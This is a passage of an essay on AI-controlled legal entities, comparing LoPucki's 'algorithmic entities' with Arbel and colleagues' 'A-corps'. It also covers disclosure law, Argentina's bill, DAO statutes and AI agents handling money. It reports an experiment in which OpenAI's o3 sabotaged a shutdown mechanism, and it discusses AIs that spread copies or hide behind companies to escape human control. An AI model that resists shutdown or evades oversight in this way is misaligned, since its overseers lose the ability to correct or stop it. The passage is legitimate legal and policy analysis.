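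The registry takes care of thin identity. For thick identity, the authors rely on an AI's need for money and computing power to achieve almost anything. If a manager shares its key with an AI that has different goals, that AI may spend the company's money on them, and the law will not help the manager get it back. So if one copy of an assistant is trying to book a flight to Istanbul and another to Copenhagen, the copy with the key has good reason to give the other very limited permissions. Some managers will make bad mistakes, and their companies will run out of money. The surviving companies should be groups of AI systems with goals similar enough that a fine on the company affects them all.

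This is a prediction from economic theory. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which readers can watch language models respond to changing legal penalties. The simulation bears on whether AI systems respond to incentives, but for the prediction to hold, AI systems would also have to form stable companies whose boundaries match their goals.

### Disguise or handle

Arbel and colleagues name LoPucki as a supporter of bans and say that their analysis turns arguments like his "on their head". LoPucki feared that having a company would let a program pass as an ordinary business, while Arbel and colleagues want to give programs companies so that victims and courts have a legal entity to act against.

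The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an A-corp need not be an algorithmic entity in LoPucki's sense. It has a human owner, who could take out the money and close it down. It must also disclose its owners, as LoPucki wanted every company to do. An inattentive owner of an A-corp would be much like the human who agrees to everything, except that the owner's name is on record and some of their money is at stake.

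The two positions still depend on different assumptions:

| | LoPucki | Arbel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Companies can conceal what controls them, and governments will not stop this | Governments can make AI systems register and make businesses check |
| Ownership | No human owns the entity or can overrule it | A known human owns it and can lose money |
| Incentives | Penalties may change an entity's methods but not its goals | Changing its methods is enough, because it needs resources to reach its goals |

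Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary registration to produce enough disclosure. Someone hit by a self-driving car never chose to deal with its operator, a dishonest AI can lie about its identity, and some customers would rather not know. They therefore want the law to require A-corps for AI systems that act in public, and to penalize businesses that fail to check. They mention LoPucki's worry that companies will move to the laxest jurisdiction, and answer that a government can enforce the rules where an AI needs access to resources such as American markets or computing power.

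That is a good answer to charter competition, since it doesn't depend on Delaware or the Cayman Islands giving up any fees. If it worked, an unregistered program would be unable to do much lawful business, which is roughly what LoPucki wanted. But a seller has to know that the buyer is an AI. The easiest way around the rule would be to use a willing human, such as Bayern's collaborator. The program could have the human place the order, or could use an ordinary LLC and say that a person runs it.

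The two sides start from nearly the same view of AI's incentives. LoPucki thought an algorithmic entity would care about its survival only as a means to its goals, and Arbel and colleagues need no stronger assumption. The threat of losing its assets should deter a program that wants to run a warehouse for twenty years, but it should do little to deter one whose goal is a single attack, which might be willing to spend everything it has. Arbel and colleagues promise to address "catastrophic one-shot harms" and criminals who switch identities, but devote none of their three sections on objections to either.

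Copies of an AI are also a problem for deterrence. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models may care about what happens to their copies. They say their proposal can handle this if the copies are inside the same A-corp, but LoPucki's copies are in separate companies, perhaps in separate countries. Seizing one company's assets might then deter the others no more than punishing one person deters another. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each new A-corp to discourage AIs from spreading copies this way. That cost would have to be much higher than the fees LoPucki found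 for ordinary companies.

Successful A-corps could also grow very rich. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can tax them and redistribute the money, and that voters can keep AI out of critical sectors or limit how large an A-corp may become. LoPucki expected wealthy algorithmic entities to spend money on politics to prevent such laws.

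## What registries, new laws and AI agents show

LoPucki expected governments to fail to control algorithmic entities because the entities would be hard to detect and legislatures would not want to lose registration fees. Events since 2018 are relevant to both reasons, but much of the evidence is about humans who hide behind companies rather than programs that run them.

### Companies for anonymous customers

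LoPucki based his pessimism about detection partly on experiments led by J.C. Sharman, a professor who studies money laundering. Sharman's team posed as customers of corporate service providers, businesses that register companies for other people. In the larger experiment, the team sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 providers in 181 countries. International standards require providers to collect proof of identity, but almost half did not ask for government-issued photo ID, and 22 percent required no identity documents.

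In an earlier experiment, Sharman emailed 54 providers in 22 countries on behalf of a fictitious consulting business. Forty-five sent valid replies, and 17 of them were willing to form the company for someone who supplied only a credit card and a shipping address. Bank accounts were harder to get. Two of the 17 offered an anonymous account, and five offered one without notarized identification.

Sharman went ahead with two companies. One was in the Seychelles, and its bank in Cyprus insisted on proof of his identity. The other was a Nevada corporation whose papers did not mention him. One of the five largest American banks gave it an online account after he sent a scan of his driver's license, which showed an old address.

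These experiments show that humans can own companies anonymously, but not that software controls any. Sharman or a colleague was behind every request, so there was always a person for an investigator to find. The experiments also suggest that a program would have trouble opening a bank account, because even the careless American bank wanted a document that only a human has. An initiator could open the account before giving up control, but the bank would then have the name of someone who could explain how the entity began and could no longer stop it.

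LoPucki thought stricter providers would make little difference, because founders can go directly to the registry. Delaware requires the name of an incorporator, a registered agent to receive legal papers, and a human contact for that agent, but none of them has to know who owns the company. The state's website accepted a tax report that named no director for BA 230, LoPucki's corporation without a board. People can also buy a ready-made "shelf" company, and LoPucki reported that US law did not require the seller to record who bought it.

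### A disclosure law that came and went

LoPucki called the disclosure of beneficial owners "not a presently viable reform" and cited an estimate that a 2016 bill had a 1 percent chance of passing. That bill failed, but on January 1, 2021, about three years after his article, Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act as part of a defense bill, overriding President Trump's veto.

Leddy explains in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* that the act initially required a large share of businesses to report their owners, officers and other people in control. Its supporters hoped this would expose the abuse of shell companies. The reports went to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, and had to include an image of each owner's identity document. LoPucki had complained that the version before Congress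 in 2017 would not require copies of documents and would leave states to collect the information.

The act also covered foreign companies that registered to do business in the United States, so an initiator could not avoid it just by forming a company in the Caymans and registering it in California. LoPucki had argued that a rule would have little effect until nearly every jurisdiction adopted it, but a jurisdiction with a large market can demand information from companies formed elsewhere.

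Congress did not write the act with programs in mind. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards, defines a beneficial owner as a human being. FinCEN likewise assumed in its guidance that every reporting company would have at least one. Two companies that owned each other and were run by a program would have had nobody to name truthfully. They could have filed a false report, and FinCEN might not have noticed, but filing it would have been a crime that investigators could pursue.

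The duty to report took effect in January 2024, and courts suspended and revived it in a series of lawsuits the following winter. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies and US persons through an interim rule. On August 11, 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced a final rule making the exemption permanent. The rule took effect three days later, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026).

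FinCEN will also delete the information it has already collected about anyone it reasonably believes to be a US person. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report the foreign individuals who own or control them, but they no longer have to name the Americans who helped them register. So an initiator who wants to stay hidden from the federal government now has a reason to prefer an American company to a foreign one.

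The law firm Butler Snow, in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026), thought the exemption was "not necessarily" the end of the act for domestic companies. The exemption is a regulation and the act is still law, so a later administration could try to restore the reporting duty.

LoPucki was therefore wrong that Congress would not pass such a law, but closer to right about the result. His explanation is harder to confirm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the change as relief from red tape for small businesses. LoPucki had heard similar arguments from opponents of the earlier bills and suspected the real reason was that many buyers of companies wanted to stay anonymous. Either motive could have led to the 2026 rule. Charter competition is a weaker explanation, because the decision came from a federal department that does not depend on registration fees.

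### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government has come closer than any American state to advertising companies without humans. On May 29, 2026, it sent Congress a bill to overhaul the country's companies law. The law firm Marval, in *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* (2026), describes freedom of contract as the bill's central principle. Shareholders could set any operating rules for a company that did not violate mandatory law. Bayern's method relies on the same freedom in American LLC law.

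The column *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create 'non-human companies'* (2026), on the site QOSHE, reported that President Javier Milei wanted to make Argentina an ideal destination for technology investment. It described companies that AI alone would manage. The bill also covers decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose rules run as code on a blockchain.

The draft was less radical than the advertising. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports that human shareholders would be optional and that a company could sign contracts and hold assets by itself. But even the most autonomous form, modeled on a DAO, would need two humans:

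- A legal representative would bind the organization whenever an act requires a person's signature.
- A promoter would have unlimited liability for the organization's obligations at formation.

Neither requirement clearly excludes the entity from LoPucki's definition. A representative who only signs papers would be the kind of human he thought an algorithmic entity could employ. The promoter resembles an initiator, who could pay the debts from formation and then leave. Fossaceca, in *Algocracia y DAO*, adds that an administrator would be liable for harm caused by deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of power, or violations of the law, the organization's statute or the instructions of its competent body. An administrator who faithfully carried out lawful instructions would seem to face little risk of liability. Whether such an organization counted as an algorithmic entity would therefore depend on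 whether any human could overrule or change the program.

Senators questioned the plan in June. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, lists objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, reports that Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister who sponsored the bill, answered that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe; LoPucki's argument about deterrence is one reason to think they would be.

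In August, the government backed down on automated companies without human participation. iProfesional reported in *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) that these companies would have to include a responsible person. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, promised much firmer responsibility for them, with "responsables físicos" (human beings).

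The details were looser than that phrase suggests. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), the responsible party could be a human or a legal person, and Bullrich said the management body would need at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. A legal person can be another company, and if a program also ran that company, Argentina would have recreated LoPucki's arrangement of two companies that manage each other. To prevent this, the final text would have to require a human somewhere in the chain with real power over the software.

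The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina, includes human responsibility in its title. It covers automated companies, DAOs and the identification of beneficial owners, so its sponsors evidently thought the law could accept new kinds of company and still require disclosure.

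The government's bill was still in a Senate committee on August 20. Criticism continued despite the promised changes, and in late September experts told the news agency EFE that the plan would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (*Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026). EFE still called the plan a bill then, and no vote appears to have followed.

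The first draft fits LoPucki's prediction fairly well. A government saw permissive company law as a way to compete, and proposed to remove requirements that other countries keep. But Milei wanted technology investment, not a registry's annual fees, which is closer to Loewenstein's view that states gain more from a company's operations than from its charter. The government's retreat also counts against LoPucki. He expected competition to make restrictions politically impossible, but ordinary domestic criticism was enough to make the government offer one before the bill left committee. The evidence will be stronger once there is a statute and companies have had a chance to choose it or a more permissive country.

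### Wyoming, Utah and Idaho

Wyoming took a more modest step in 2021, when it allowed LLCs to register as DAOs. Founders must declare how far an algorithm will manage the company. The law explicitly recognizes algorithmic management, so founders do not have to infer that it is allowed from an ordinary LLC statute, as Bayern did.

As enacted, however, the statute lets an algorithmically managed DAO form only if its smart contracts, the programs that carry out its rules, can be updated or modified. If the members can vote to change the code, the company falls outside LoPucki's definition. But the requirement does not guarantee that a human will hold the power to change the code, and a founder might try to give that power to another program. The statute also provides for dissolution if a DAO approves no proposals and takes no action for a year, which would apply to an abandoned shell but not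 to a company whose program keeps trading.

Tennessee passed its own DAO law in 2022, and Utah passed one in 2023. This looks like the copying that LoPucki's theory predicts, although a legislature might copy another state's law simply because it likes the idea.

Other laws seem to go in the opposite direction. A 2022 Idaho statute denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. In 2024 Utah prohibited its government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI. The Utah ban also covers bodies of water, plants and the weather, so the legislature was clearly thinking about more than business law.

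These bans probably do not reach algorithmic entities. In Bayern's arrangement the LLC is the legal person and the program remains property, so Utah does not have to recognize the program as a legal person. A judge could decide that the arrangement is AI personhood in effect, but would have to explain why an LLC loses its status because of how it makes decisions. Neither statute bans programs from controlling entities, which is the prohibition LoPucki thought necessary.

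The bans are therefore a poor test of his prediction that legislatures will not act. Utah can refuse to recognize AI as a person and still sell LLCs and DAOs on the same terms. A better test would be whether any state gives up registrations by refusing to charter companies that programs control. Even that state would normally respect the governance of an LLC formed elsewhere, under the internal affairs doctrine. LoPucki warned that the US Supreme Court had come close to making that doctrine a constitutional requirement and that Delaware's highest court had already done so. If those courts are right, a state that refused to respect another state's algorithmic LLC could face a constitutional challenge.

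### AI agents with money

AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, have begun to handle money. Two well-known cases show that these agents are far from being algorithmic entities.

In 2024 the New Zealand developer Andy Ayrey put a chatbot called Truth Terminal on the social network X. The investor Marc Andreessen sent the bot $50,000 in bitcoin that July. In October a stranger created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, based on a joke religion the bot had been posting about. The bot promoted the coin, people sent the bot tokens, and its holdings passed a million dollars at market prices.

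The bot Truth Terminal could not legally own anything, although headlines called it a millionaire. The coins belonged to a person or an organization. Ayrey ran the software, could turn it off, and controlled the wallet. He later set up a foundation, the Truth Collective, to look after the bot's property. Truth Terminal therefore fails LoPucki's definition on two counts, since humans kept control and the program did not run a legal entity.

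The case does support LoPucki's assumption that some initiators would act from curiosity, since Ayrey's project began as an experiment. Truth Terminal also raised money without selling a product or deceiving anyone about being a bot. An initiator might therefore not need to leave a program a large sum if strangers are willing to donate it.

The second case closely resembles Bayern's vending machine. In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, had a version of the Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and answered customers. People at Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

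Claudius lost money, and the value of the business fell from about $1,000 to below $800. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. On April 1 it announced it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. A second phase later in 2025, with newer models and better tools, did considerably better.

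The money and stock belonged to the companies that ran the experiment, and their staff could change the agent's instructions or stop it at any time. Claudius ran a business day to day but did not control a legal entity, so it does not meet LoPucki's definition either.

The shop is relevant to LoPucki's belief in 2018 that software could already operate vending machines. Seven years later, a far more advanced model failed to run one small shop at a profit on its first attempt. A simple machine with fixed prices would have been easier to run, but much less able to negotiate, adapt or hide. The shop did better in the second phase, which suggests that this obstacle is temporary.

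### Why nobody knows how many there are

No confirmed algorithmic entity, criminal or lawful, appears to have come to light. Forming an LLC is cheap, and instructions for creating an algorithmic entity have been public since 2014. People who build one out of curiosity would probably want others to know, as Ayrey did, so if many lawful ones existed, at least a few founders should have announced themselves. But software that can run a business for long without help is recent, so serious attempts have been possible for only a few years.

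The absence means much less for criminal entities. A registry records names and addresses, not who or what makes the decisions. Companies can own other companies in several countries, and an investigator who reaches the end of the chain and finds no owner will usually suspect a well-hidden human. Someone who admits to signing papers for a stranger may not know whether the stranger is a person.

LoPucki's strict definition makes algorithmic entities even harder to count. Proving that no human can overrule the program would require examining the code, the passwords and the contracts, and even then the founder might have kept a secret way to regain control. A company that looks like an algorithmic entity may have a human owner who has not needed to intervene, and a
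real algorithmic entity may have a paid director who appears to run it.
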